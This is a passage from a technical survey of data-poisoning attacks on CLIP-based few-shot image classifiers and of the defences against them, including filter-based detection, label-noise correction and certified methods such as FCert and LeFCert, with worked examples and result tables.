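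5. Add up the absolute changes in the scores:

$$U = \lVert h(r(S),q) - h(S,q)\rVert_1 .$$

If $U$ is above a threshold, the user rejects the class. Filtering should hardly change the embedding of a clean photograph, but it should remove some of the attacker's changes from a poisoned one and so move its embedding away from that of $q$, which still contains those changes.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It did poorly when trained only to reproduce pixels, so the researchers also trained it to preserve the features that the few-shot classifier computes. The simplest filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window. A third rebuilds the picture from a random selection of its pixels, favouring smooth areas, and a fourth adds random noise.

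Tan and colleagues tested the method on 5-way 5-shot tasks with Mini-ImageNet and the CUB bird photographs. Besides ProtoNet, they used RelationNet and the Cross-Attention Network, which learn how to compare support and test images. They attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel by up to 12 on a scale of 255, and with CW-SGD, which penalises large changes instead of capping them. The table gives the detection scores on Mini-ImageNet. A score is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned class has a higher $U$ than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

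| Filter | RelationNet, PGD | RelationNet, CW-SGD | Cross-Attention, PGD | Cross-Attention, CW-SGD | ProtoNet, PGD | ProtoNet, CW-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Median | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.998 | 0.945 |
| Rebuilt from random pixels | 0.813 | 0.520 | 0.938 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.960 |
| Random noise | 0.765 | 0.455 | 0.657 | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.902 |

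The autoencoder scored at least 0.942 in every test on the bird photographs. The median filter is nearly as good and needs no training, so it would be the easier choice for CLIP users. But there seems to be no published test of the method on CLIP.

The 0.007 in the last row means that $U$ separates clean from poisoned classes almost perfectly, but in reverse, since almost every clean class had a higher $U$ than the poisoned ones. A user who didn't know the direction was reversed would reject the clean classes. The choice of filter therefore matters a great deal, and it's hard to verify without poisoned examples to test it on.

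A detector with high scores can also raise many false alarms, because poisoning is probably rare. Suppose the user sets a threshold that catches 99% of poisoned classes and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. If one class in 1,000 is poisoned, the user will get about ten false alarms for every real detection.

The method also gets weaker when only one of the five images is poisoned. In a fifth of the random splits, that image is set aside, so the filter isn't applied to it. Tan and colleagues found that detection still worked reasonably well and suggest averaging $U$ over several splits. They also point out that altering a single image does less damage. That is true of their attack, which targets every test image of a class, but a feature collision that targets one test image may need only one support example.

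### Could an attacker who knows the filter pass?

Tan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the few-shot classifier but designed the attacks without taking the filter into account. An attacker who knows about the filter could include it in the search for poisoned images. In feature collision, for example, the attacker could require both the altered picture $x$ and its filtered version $r(x)$ to have embeddings close to the test image's. The attacker could also subtract a multiple of $U$ from the quantity the attack maximises. The autoencoder is a neural network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through the encoder.

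These extra conditions leave the attacker fewer pictures to choose from, and meeting them all may require visible changes. Keeping the autoencoder secret could also help. The attacker could train a substitute, but attacks on few-shot classifiers have transferred poorly between encoders, and the same may be true of filters. The scores of 0.99 were measured against an attacker who ignores the defence, however, so without an experiment they are weak evidence of how it would perform against one who tries to evade it.

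Some poisoned examples are unaltered photographs, so the median filter has nothing to remove and affects them much as it affects clean ones. The attacker may have mislabelled a photograph, or picked it from thousands because its embedding is unusual.

### Robust to altered test images, but not to altered examples

Instead of looking for altered images, a developer can train the network to tolerate them. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, did this with a method called adversarial querying. In each training round, the developer draws a small task, fits a classifier to its clean support set, alters the task's test images to make the classifier fail, and adjusts the network to get the altered images right. In symbols, the developer looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

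$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big].$$

$A(\theta,S)$ is the classifier's parameters after fitting on the support set $S$, and $\delta$ is the change to the test image $x$. The table gives results for 5-shot tasks on Mini-ImageNet with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet both fit a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, much like a linear probe.

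| Classifier | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, altered test images | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 70.2% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| R2-D2 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 31.5% |
| MetaOptNet | 78.1% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 28.1% |

This gain comes with a drop of 15 to 18 points in accuracy on clean images. The developer also has to train the encoder, so the method can't be used with a frozen CLIP. Goldblum and colleagues also tried using adversarial training only when fitting the classifier to a task. For a 5-shot MAML model on Mini-ImageNet, this raised accuracy on altered test images from 0.03% to just 1.55%.

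In the formula, $\delta$ appears only next to the test image, so the network never learns from an altered support set. Altered support examples move the decision boundary, and several of them can push it in the same direction, while an altered test image has to cross a boundary that stays fixed. Oldewage and colleagues tested two poisoning attacks on ImageNet tasks, with pixel changes of up to 10% of the range. Their swap attack, which uses ordinary adversarial images as poison, lowered accuracy only from 54.1% to 50.9%. Adversarial support poisoning lowered it to 16.0%. A network that withstands one kind of attack may therefore fail against the other.

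The two kinds of robustness still overlap. If no permitted pixel change can move an embedding by more than a distance $d$, then $T$ altered examples can move a ProtoNet prototype by at most $Td/K$. An encoder with a small $d$ would resist both altered test images and adversarial support poisoning, which may be why the adversarial training that Oldewage and colleagues tried in 2021 helped against both. But this limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can replace whole pictures or change labels.

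Goldblum and colleagues also tried altering the support images during training. MAML then classified 22.6% of altered test images correctly, compared with 23.1% when they altered only the test images during training. Neither figure measures how well the model withstands a poisoned support set.

### Finding wrong labels with the class names

Mislabelled examples are easier to find with CLIP than with an image-only model, because users can check each label with the text encoder, which doesn't depend on the support set. If a picture in the "dog" folder is more similar to "a photo of a cat" than to "a photo of a dog", the label may be wrong.

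Much of the relevant research concerns accidental labeling errors, called label noise. *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023) studied prompt learning with 16 examples per class and up to 50% of the labels wrong. *NLPrompt* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used text embeddings to sort the examples. Its method uses optimal transport to assign all the images to classes at once, maximizing the total similarity between images and class names while giving each class an equal share of the images. An image whose assigned class differs from its label goes into a "noisy" group.

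NLPrompt keeps the noisy group but trains on it with the mean absolute error instead of cross-entropy. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to an example's label. Training raises that label's score in proportion to $1-p$ with cross-entropy, $-\log p$, and to $2p(1-p)$ with the mean absolute error, $2(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, these values are 0.99 and about 0.02, so a label with a very low probability has almost no effect under the mean absolute error.

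Two methods build on this. *TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) replaces an image's label outright, but only after assigning the image to the same different class with high confidence for several rounds of training, usually eight. *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment* (Niu and Xue, 2026) compares patches of each image with several prompts per class before deciding which labels to correct.

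The table gives accuracy with 16 examples per class and CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. "Random" means a wrong label can be any other class. "Fixed" means all mislabeled examples from one class get the same wrong label, which is usually harder to handle and closer to what an attacker would do.

| Dataset and method | Random, 12.5% wrong | Random, 50% | Random, 75% | Fixed, 12.5% wrong | Fixed, 50% | Fixed, 75% |
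|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102, CoOp | 88.9% | 70.1% | 37.2% | 87.0% | 42.6% | 12.6% |
| Flowers102, NLPrompt | 93.9% | 89.9% | 76.8% | 93.8% | 81.1% | 55.3% |
| Flowers102, TecoPrompt | 94.0% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 94.1% | 89.4% | 66.6% |
| EuroSAT, CoOp | 76.5% | 52.3% | 26.7% | 76.0% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| EuroSAT, NLPrompt | 82.5% | 66.7% | 43.8% | 80.1% | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| EuroSAT, TecoPrompt | 83.5% | 72.7% | 52.1% | 81.1% | 63.7% | 33.7% |

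The methods do well on flowers even when half of the labels are wrong, but less well on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, probably because CLIP's class names are a poor guide there. To test the role of the text, Pan and colleagues replaced the text embeddings with random starting points, and average accuracy on Flowers102 fell from 92.0% to 80.9%.

Food101N, a set of food photographs from the web with natural labelling errors, is the closest of these tests to a downloaded support set. CoOp reached 69.5% accuracy on it, NLPrompt 76.5% and TecoPrompt 78.7%. With only four examples per class, Niu and Xue's method reached 76.1% and NLPrompt 70.6%.

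Shao and colleagues also counted the corrections on OxfordPets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where 296 of the 592 labels were wrong. TecoPrompt replaced 234 labels and got 222 of them right, but it also changed six correct labels to wrong ones. About 14% of the set was mislabelled afterwards. The mistakes were mainly between breeds that look alike, such as the Bengal and the Egyptian Mau. An attacker who can change labels would presumably pick such pairs.

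Relabelling every image can also lower accuracy if most of the labels are already right. On DTD, a texture dataset, Niu and Xue found that relabelling every image by optimal transport lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.6% when 25% of the labels were wrong. Correcting only the suspicious labels raised it to 63.1%. A poisoned support set may well contain only one or two bad examples in 50, so a user would be better off checking the flagged images than letting the software relabel everything.

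### When the label is right

In all of these experiments, the images are unaltered and only the labels are wrong. Clean-label poisoning alters the images and keeps the labels correct, so someone who looks for wrong labels will not find the poisoned examples.

CLIP might still help users detect a feature collision, such as a cat picture altered to have the same embedding as a dog photograph. If the targeted dog photograph is typical, the class name nearest to the altered picture will be "dog", although the picture is labelled "cat". Nobody appears to have tested this, but it suggests that a crude feature collision is easier to detect with the text encoder than by eye.

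A careful attacker can probably avoid the basic check. In a task with five classes, it uses only an image's similarities to the five class names, while the embedding has hundreds of dimensions. The attacker can keep all five similarities unchanged by moving the embedding only in directions perpendicular to the text embeddings. This changes how close the example is to the test image without changing the result of the check. The push-away attack gives the attacker even more freedom, since an altered dog picture can move far from a particular dog picture and still be closer to "dog" than to any other class name. Comparing patches, as Niu and Xue do, would give the attacker more conditions to meet.

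### Choosing the sources

Since software checks have these gaps, the most dependable precaution is to control where the images come from. If users take the photographs themselves and keep the files secure, outsiders can't alter them. At one picture a minute, 50 images take less than an hour, but the 16,000 images in 16-shot ImageNet would take about 267 hours. Users may not be able to take their own pictures of a rare disease or a satellite view. Home-made sets also tend to use the same camera, background and lighting throughout, which can reduce accuracy on images from elsewhere. For face recognition the extra work is small, because staff can photograph each person at enrolment instead of accepting files.

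If the images have to come from the web, the user can look for another copy of each one and compare the two. A difference may reveal tampering, but it may also come from compression or resizing, and many images have no second copy. Without one, the user can spot only crude changes by eye.

Taking each example from a different website limits what one attacker can do, but raises the chance of including a poisoned example. If 1% of websites are malicious, taking a class's ten examples from ten unrelated sites instead of one raises the chance of at least one poisoned example from 1% to 9.6%, but makes it extremely unlikely that half of them are poisoned. Using more sources therefore helps a classifier that tolerates one bad example, but may hurt Tip-Adapter with a sharp weighting, where a single example can decide the label.

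The user can also build a separate classifier from each of three sources and compare their predictions. A feature collision planted in one source should affect only that source's classifier, and the other two can outvote it if they agree. For a 5-way 10-shot task, this takes 150 images instead of 50. Dividing the same 50 images among three classifiers avoids collecting more but leaves each with three or four examples per class, which makes each one less accurate. Classifiers built from clean sources will also disagree on difficult images, so someone has to look at those cases. The sources have to be separate, since the same photograph often appears on many websites.

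## How can a prediction be proved safe against a given number of poisoned examples?

Software that looks for poisoned examples may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible attack up to a given size. It combines the support examples so that a few of them can change the result only by a limited amount, whatever they contain, so it doesn't have to find the poisoned ones.

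### What a certificate promises

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines a certificate as a guaranteed lower bound on how much an attacker must change the training data to change the prediction for one test input. In few-shot classification, Wang and colleagues call this bound the certified poisoning size, $T^*$. If $T^* = 3$ for a photograph, no attacker can change its predicted label by altering three support examples, whether by editing pixels, replacing pictures or falsifying labels.

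A certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always outputs "cat" would have a certificate for every picture, however many examples were poisoned. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose $T^*$ is at least $T$. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and 70 of those have a $T^*$ of 3 or more. Its certified accuracy is 90% at $T = 0$ and 70% at $T = 3$. An attacker who can alter three examples can't push accuracy below 70%, even by preparing a new poisoned support set for every photograph.

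In experiments, researchers compute certificates from a clean support set, but a user has only the downloaded set, which may already contain poison. If the attacker altered at most $T$ examples, the clean set differs from the downloaded one in at most $T$ examples, so a certificate of size $T$ for the downloaded set guarantees that the clean set would have given the same label. The user still has to judge whether an attacker could have altered more than $T$ examples.

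### Voting defences

The older certified defences train or consult many voters, and each poisoned example can reach only some of them.

Levine and Feizi's method, DPA, divides the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each and takes the most common prediction. If one altered example affects one classifier, it can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe as long as

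$$n_1 - n_2 > 2T .$$

If ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, the prediction withstands two altered examples, but a third could produce a tie. This count assumes, as Lai and colleagues do, that each altered example affects only one classifier, which is correct if every example stays in the same group when its content changes. Levine and Feizi assign examples to groups by content, so an altered picture may move from one group to another, and they count this as two changes.

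Bagging draws the groups at random, and the same example can appear in several of them. In a 5-way 10-shot task with groups of five, one poisoned example appears in about 10% of the groups, and six poisoned examples affect about 47%. If all the classifiers agreed before the attack, those trained on the unaffected groups would still form a majority. The guarantee is probabilistic because the user trains classifiers on only a sample of the possible groups.

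Nearest-neighbour voting ($k$-NN) needs no training. The user finds the $k$ support examples closest to the test input and takes the most common label among them. Altering one example can replace at most one of these neighbours, so a prediction is safe under the same condition as for DPA.

These methods were designed for large training sets. DPA could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against the addition or removal of nine training images, but the training set had 50,000. In a few-shot task, each group has only about one example per class. Voting also ignores how clear each decision was, since a neighbour very close to the test input counts the same as one only just close enough to be included.

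### FCert's trimmed distances

Wang and colleagues' FCert uses the distances themselves. For each class $c$, it measures the distance from the test input's embedding to each of the $K$ support embeddings and sorts the results, so that $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$. It discards the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest distances and averages the rest:

$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c .$$

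The classifier predicts the class with the smallest trimmed mean. The user chooses $K'$, which can be at most $(K-1)/2$, rounded down. At that maximum, trimming leaves only the middle distance if $K$ is odd, or the middle two if $K$ is even.

FCert uses squared Euclidean distance by default. For embeddings of length one, the mean squared distance to a class's examples equals $2 - 2f^\top p_c$, where $f$ is the test input's embedding and $p_c$ is the class prototype. Without trimming, FCert would therefore make the same predictions as the dot-product version of ProtoNet, so all of its protection comes from discarding the largest and smallest distances.

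Suppose a class has five examples at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and FCert discards the nearest and the farthest. The trimmed mean is $(2+3+4)/3 = 3$. An attacker who can alter one example can make the class look most distant by moving the nearest example from 1 to 5 or beyond. The sorted distances are then 2, 3, 4, 5 and the altered one, and the trimmed mean rises to $(3+4+5)/3 = 4$. Moving the example to a distance of a million would greatly increase an ordinary average, but it wouldn't raise the trimmed mean above 4, because FCert discards the largest distance.

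If a rival class has examples at distances 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, its trimmed mean is 8. An attacker can make the rival look closer by moving its farthest example to a distance of 6 or less. FCert then discards that example and the one at 9, and averages 6, 7 and 8 to get 7. Even if the attacker alters one example in each class, the first class is still closer, with a trimmed mean of at most 4 compared with at least 7 for the rival, so FCert can certify the prediction for $T = 1$.

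In general, altering $T$ examples of a class can shift the window of distances that FCert averages by at most $T$ places:

$$\overline R^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c, \qquad \underline R^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^c .$$

The first formula is the highest trimmed mean the attacker can cause and the second is the lowest. Both hold for $T \le K'$.

Wang and colleagues prove the upper bound by showing that no attack raises the trimmed mean more than moving the $T$ nearest examples out to the largest original distance. If an attacker raises the distance of some example other than the nearest, raising the nearest one to the same value instead would leave a larger distance in the list, so the trimmed mean would be at least as high. Repeating this argument shows that altering the $T$ nearest examples is at least as effective as altering any others. Moving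 them out to the largest original distance cannot lower the trimmed mean, and moving them farther does not raise it because FCert discards them. The proof of the lower bound works the same way in reverse.

### Two kinds of budget

Against an individual attack, with $T$ alterations in every class, FCert certifies the predicted class $\hat y$ if its highest possible trimmed mean is below the lowest possible one of every rival:

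$$\overline R^{\hat y}(T) < \min_{c\ne\hat y}\underline R^c(T).$$

In a group attack, with $T$ alterations in total, altering a third class would waste part of the budget. FCert therefore checks each rival separately, with every way to split the budget between it and the predicted class:

$$\overline R^{\hat y}(t) < \underline R^c(T-t)\quad\text{for all } c\ne\hat y \text{ and } t=0,\dots,T.$$

The difference between group and individual attacks matters when the classes are close. Suppose the first class still has distances of 1 to 5, with a trimmed mean of 3, and the rival has distances of 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, with a trimmed mean of 4.5. One alteration can raise the first class's trimmed mean to 4 or lower the rival's to 3.5. In a group attack, the attacker can make only one of these changes, and the first class stays closer, at 4 against 4.5 or 3 against 3.5. In an individual attack,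 the attacker can make both, and the rival becomes closer, at 3.5 against 4.

To find $T^*$, the user searches for the largest $T$ that satisfies the relevant condition. This takes only sorting and addition, without any simulated attacks.

### Could the certificate be larger?

Wang and colleagues also prove that $T^*$ is tight, meaning that some attack with $T^* + 1$ alterations will change the label or cause a tie. They build this attack from pictures already in the support set. In the last example, the attacker would replace the first class's nearest picture with a copy of its farthest one, and the rival's farthest picture with a copy of its nearest one. The trimmed means would then be 4 and 3.5, so the rival would win.

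The attack therefore doesn't need a picture with an unusual embedding, although a user might notice the duplicates. However, the bound is tight only for FCert's rule, and a different classifier might withstand more poisoned examples with the same support set.

### How well does FCert do in experiments?

Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and DINOv2 on the same image tasks they used to attack ProtoNet and linear probing. FCert discarded as many distances as it could. DPA used $K$ groups, $k$-NN used $K$ neighbours, and bagging used 1,000 random groups of $C$ examples, where $C$ is the number of classes. DPA and bagging used ProtoNet as the classifier in each group.

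Under attack, FCert had higher certified accuracy than the voting defences. Discarding more distances improved certified accuracy with little effect on clean accuracy, and the choice of distance measure made little difference. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the remaining distances by each example's similarity to the test input, but this made FCert weaker against heavy poisoning.

FCert does better against individual attacks partly because it treats each class separately. In a 5-way 5-shot task, it may withstand two altered examples per class, or ten in total. An individual attack with $T = 1$ can alter five examples in the same task, one in each of DPA's five groups, and so affect every vote. With $k$-NN, the attacker can place one example from each of the four wrong classes on top of the test input, which leaves room for only one correct neighbour and causes a five-way tie.

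The settings for bagging were also unfavourable. Drawing five examples at random gives one per class on average, but about a third of the groups will have none from the correct class. A ProtoNet classifier built from such a group can't predict that class. Larger groups would avoid this, but a poisoned example would then appear in more of them.

Lai and colleagues reran FCert, DPA and $k$-NN as baselines for their own method, which also uses the class names. The table gives their certified accuracy for 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. $T$ is the total number of altered examples, so the results are for group attacks.

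| Images and method | No poisoning | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, $k$-NN | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, $k$-NN | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Birds, $k$-NN | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
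| Birds, DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| Birds, FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |

FCert clearly beats $k$-NN at $T = 3$, but its lead over DPA is much less certain. On the bird photographs, DPA beat FCert at $T = 1$ and matched it at $T = 3$. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so a four-point gap is a difference of two images. FCert may have a solid advantage over DPA against individual attacks but only a small one against group attacks.

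In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues used one support set per dataset and 100 test images per class. On *tiered*ImageNet, they measured FCert's certified accuracy, the share of images for which it could guarantee the correct label with $T$ of the 50 support examples poisoned. It was 88% without poisoning, 82% at $T = 1$, 76% at $T = 2$, 64% at $T = 3$, 49% at $T = 4$ and zero at $T = 5$.

These guarantees cost almost no computing time. Wang and colleagues measured the time per test image on the bird photographs with CLIP:

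| Method | Building the classifier | Classifying one image |
|---|---|---|
| FCert | 7.6 ms | 0.36 ms |
| ProtoNet | 8.7 ms | 0.34 ms |
| $k$-NN | 8.9 ms | 0.39 ms |
| DPA | 10.1 ms | 0.41 ms |
| Linear probing | 112.3 ms | 0.52 ms |
| Bagging | 283.5 ms | 13.92 ms |

### Why the guarantees stop at half a class

All three methods in the accuracy table drop to zero at $T = 5$. With ten votes, five changes turn even a unanimous result into a tie. With ten examples per class, FCert can discard at most the four smallest and four largest distances, so the distance for one of five altered examples may end up in the average. Lai and colleagues note that a distance with an upper limit, such as cosine distance, still allows a finite bound slightly beyond that point, but no image in their tests had small enough distances for this to help.

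For individual attacks, the limit at half a class applies to any rule that learns what each label means only from the examples. Suppose a user has ten cat pictures and ten dog pictures, and the attacker moves five cats into the "dog" folder and five dogs into the "cat" folder. Each folder now has five of each animal. A second user has the same pictures but uses "cat" to mean dogs and "dog" to mean cats. The attacker can swap five of each for this user too, choosing them so that every picture ends up under the same label as it did for the first user. Both users then have identical support sets.

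A classifier that sees only these folders must treat both users the same way. Given a new picture of a cat, it should answer "cat" for the first user and "dog" for the second, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. More data of the same kind or a better encoder doesn't help. An encoder that separates the two animals perfectly would reveal that the folders are mixed, but not which animal belongs in which folder. A person could sort the pictures correctly because they know what the words mean. One labelled picture from a trusted source would also be enough to match the animals to the folders.

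When the number of examples per class, $K$, is odd, the attacker must poison $(K+1)/2$ examples in each class to make every rule fail. No such rule can therefore guarantee a $T$ higher than $(K-1)/2$, rounded down, against individual attacks for both users. FCert reaches this limit when the classes are far enough apart.

Guarantees against group attacks have more room for improvement. Swapping half the examples of two classes takes ten alterations in a 10-shot task, but FCert's guarantee ends at four. Suppose a classifier counts how many examples of each class lie within a fixed distance of the test input and picks the class with the highest count. If all ten examples of the correct class are within that distance and no others are, the attacker needs ten alterations to force a tie, because each one changes a single class's count by one. Real classes overlap, so the actual tolerance would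 be lower. Researchers have used a similar voting rule, called radius nearest neighbours, with larger training sets, but Wang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. It would be worth testing on CLIP.

### The lethal dose conjecture

A more general limit concerns how much clean data a task requires. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a test input right, no learner can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. (The first author is Wenxiao Wang, whereas Yanting Wang led the work on FCert.)

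The reasoning is that if a task requires $n$ clean examples and $N/n$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ will contain about one poisoned example on average. Such a sample is therefore unlikely to contain enough clean data. In a support set of 50, the lethal dose would be around ten poisoned examples for a task that requires five clean ones, and around two for a task that requires 25.

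These numbers are rough because the conjecture ignores constant factors. The true limits could be several times higher or lower, which matters a great deal with 50 examples. The conjecture is more useful for predicting how the limit changes in proportion to the examples needed. If an encoder halves the number of examples a user needs, a good defence should tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned ones.

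Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for several idealised tasks. One closely resembles few-shot classification with an encoder so good that it already groups the images perfectly by class. The learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group, which takes a number of clean examples proportional to the number of classes, $C$. An attacker can defeat any learner by swapping all the labels of two classes. This changes a share of $2/C$ of the data, or 20 of 50 examples in a 5-way task. The half-swap described above changes only ten, but the conjecture leaves out constant factors such as this factor of two.

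The conjecture has also been proved for classes whose points follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. A test input almost equally far from the two nearest class centres requires many clean examples to classify, and an attacker needs few poisoned ones to change its label. The conjecture therefore applies to each test input separately, which fits the finding that some images are much easier to attack than others.

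If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence when the training set is large. Dividing $N$ examples into groups of $n$ gives $N/n$ classifiers that are each usually right, and an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of them to win the vote. The remaining way to improve DPA is to use classifiers that learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi did this by training on randomly altered copies of the images. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples DPA could tolerate on CIFAR-10, and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

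The conjecture is still unproved in general. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that it may overestimate what an attacker can do to many test inputs at once, since changing different predictions may require different poisoned examples. The conjecture also covers only models that learn what the labels mean from the training data, so it doesn't apply to zero-shot CLIP.

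### What the proofs take for granted

FCert's proof assumes that no one has tampered with the encoder. If an attacker has modified CLIP, even clean support examples may have misleading distances to the test input, and FCert would then certify a wrong label. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a concern because known attacks on pre-training data either affect only a few chosen images or require control of the whole dataset, but that reasoning doesn't cover modified copies of CLIP.

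The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't change the test input. Altering the test image changes its distance to every support example, including the clean ones, and trimming can't correct for that. Backdoors are a borderline case because the attacker alters both the support set and the test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting defences still work if the trigger wouldn't fool a classifier trained on clean data. The same reasoning applies to FCert if the user computes the certificate for the image with the trigger. But an attacker can design a trigger that changes the embedding enough to cause a mistake without any poisoning.

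The certificate also depends on the limit $T$ being realistic, which it may not be if one website supplied a whole class.

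## Do the class names make the classifier harder to poison?

A zero-shot classifier compares the test image only with the class names, so an attacker can't poison it through the support set. Even replacing all 50 examples of a 5-way 10-shot task has no effect. The classifier's certified accuracy therefore equals its ordinary accuracy at every poisoning size $T$. Users can fall back on zero-shot classification, and any defence that does use examples should have higher certified accuracy than the zero-shot classifier at the poisoning size the user is worried about.

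The immunity covers only the support set. Someone who poisons the pre-training data can still corrupt the text embeddings, and someone who alters the test image can still fool a zero-shot model (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025, *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*). The text encoder also has weaknesses, which researchers had hardly studied before Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues trained a more robust one (2025, *Robustness in Both Domains*). These weaknesses could matter to a shop that takes its class names from sellers' product titles. Users also lose the immunity if they try several sentences on the support set and keep the one that scores best, since poisoned examples can then influence the choice.

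A classifier can improve on plain zero-shot accuracy without labelled examples. *Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP* (Martin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classifies test images in batches of 75 and uses the similarities within a batch to correct individual predictions. This raised accuracy on ImageNet tasks by nearly 20%. But each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch, which gives an attacker who can submit several test images a new way to interfere.

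Class names can also help classifiers that learn from examples. *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* attributes the robustness of prompt learning partly to the fixed class-name tokens, which reduce the effect of mislabelled examples on training. This is an experimental finding about wrong labels and does not guarantee robustness against an attacker.

### How LeFCert combines names and examples

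Lai and colleagues designed LeFCert (Language-empowered Few-shot Certification) to provide such a guarantee. It extends FCert, which ranks classes by a trimmed mean of the distances between the test image and the support examples. LeFCert uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and lies between 0 and 2. For each class $c$ it computes:

- $p_i^c$, the distances from the test image to the class's $K$ support examples;
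- $q_i^c$, the distances from those examples to the text embedding $t_c$ of the class name;
- $d(f,t_c)$, the distance from the test image's embedding $f$ to the class name.

It sorts the $p_i^c$ and the $q_i^c$ separately, from smallest to largest, and discards the $M$ smallest and $M$ largest of each. The score is

$$R^c=\sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M}p_i^c+\lambda\,\bar q^{\,c}\,d(f,t_c),\qquad \bar q^{\,c}=\frac{1}{K-2M}\sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M}q_i^c ,$$

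and the class with the smallest score wins. The sum of the $p_i^c$ is the image term, and the rest is the text term. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall influence of the class names. Lai and colleagues use 25 for images, and with $\lambda=0$ LeFCert becomes FCert.

Treating the class name as one more example, as *Multimodality Helps Unimodality* (2023) does to train linear classifiers, would be simpler but would achieve little in FCert. CLIP's image embeddings lie apart from its text embeddings (the modality gap). The class name would therefore usually be farther from the test image than any photograph of the class, and FCert would discard it as an outlier.

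*Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that CLIP's training compares images only with texts, so it doesn't directly control the distance between two images. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) notes that researchers have questioned whether few-shot methods can treat image-image and image-text similarities equally, since the two have different distributions. LeFCert keeps them in separate terms, but the user must still choose a $\lambda$ that balances them.

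### The guarantee

If an attacker alters $T^c\le M$ examples of class $c$, both of the ranges that LeFCert keeps after trimming can shift by at most $T^c$ places. Write $P^c(s)$ for the sum of the $p_i^c$ in places $M+1+s$ to $K-M+s$, and $Q^c(s)$ for the average of the $q_i^c$ in the same places. With $s=0$ these are the ranges in the score itself. The highest and lowest scores the attacker could cause are then at most and at least

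$$\overline R^c(T^c)=P^c(T^c)+\lambda\,Q^c(T^c)\,d(f,t_c),\qquad \underline R^c(T^c)=P^c(-T^c)+\lambda\,Q^c(-T^c)\,d(f,t_c).$$

Lai and colleagues' theorem lists the distances from largest to smallest, but these formulas require them from smallest to largest, as in its supporting lemma. Using the theorem's order would put the upper bound below the actual score.

With these bounds, LeFCert certifies a prediction under the same condition as FCert does for group attacks. The predicted class's upper bound must stay below a rival's lower bound for every way the attacker could split the $T$ alterations between the two classes.

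An example with invented similarities shows how the names can help. Each class has ten examples, and LeFCert discards four distances at each end, leaving the middle two. For those two, the test image has an average similarity of 0.80 in the true class and 0.70 in a rival class. Its similarity to the class name is 0.28 for the true class and 0.22 for the rival. In both classes, the examples have a typical similarity of 0.28 to their own class name. The scores are

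$$\text{true: } 0.40+25\times0.72\times0.72=13.36,\qquad \text{rival: } 0.60+25\times0.72\times0.78=14.64 .$$

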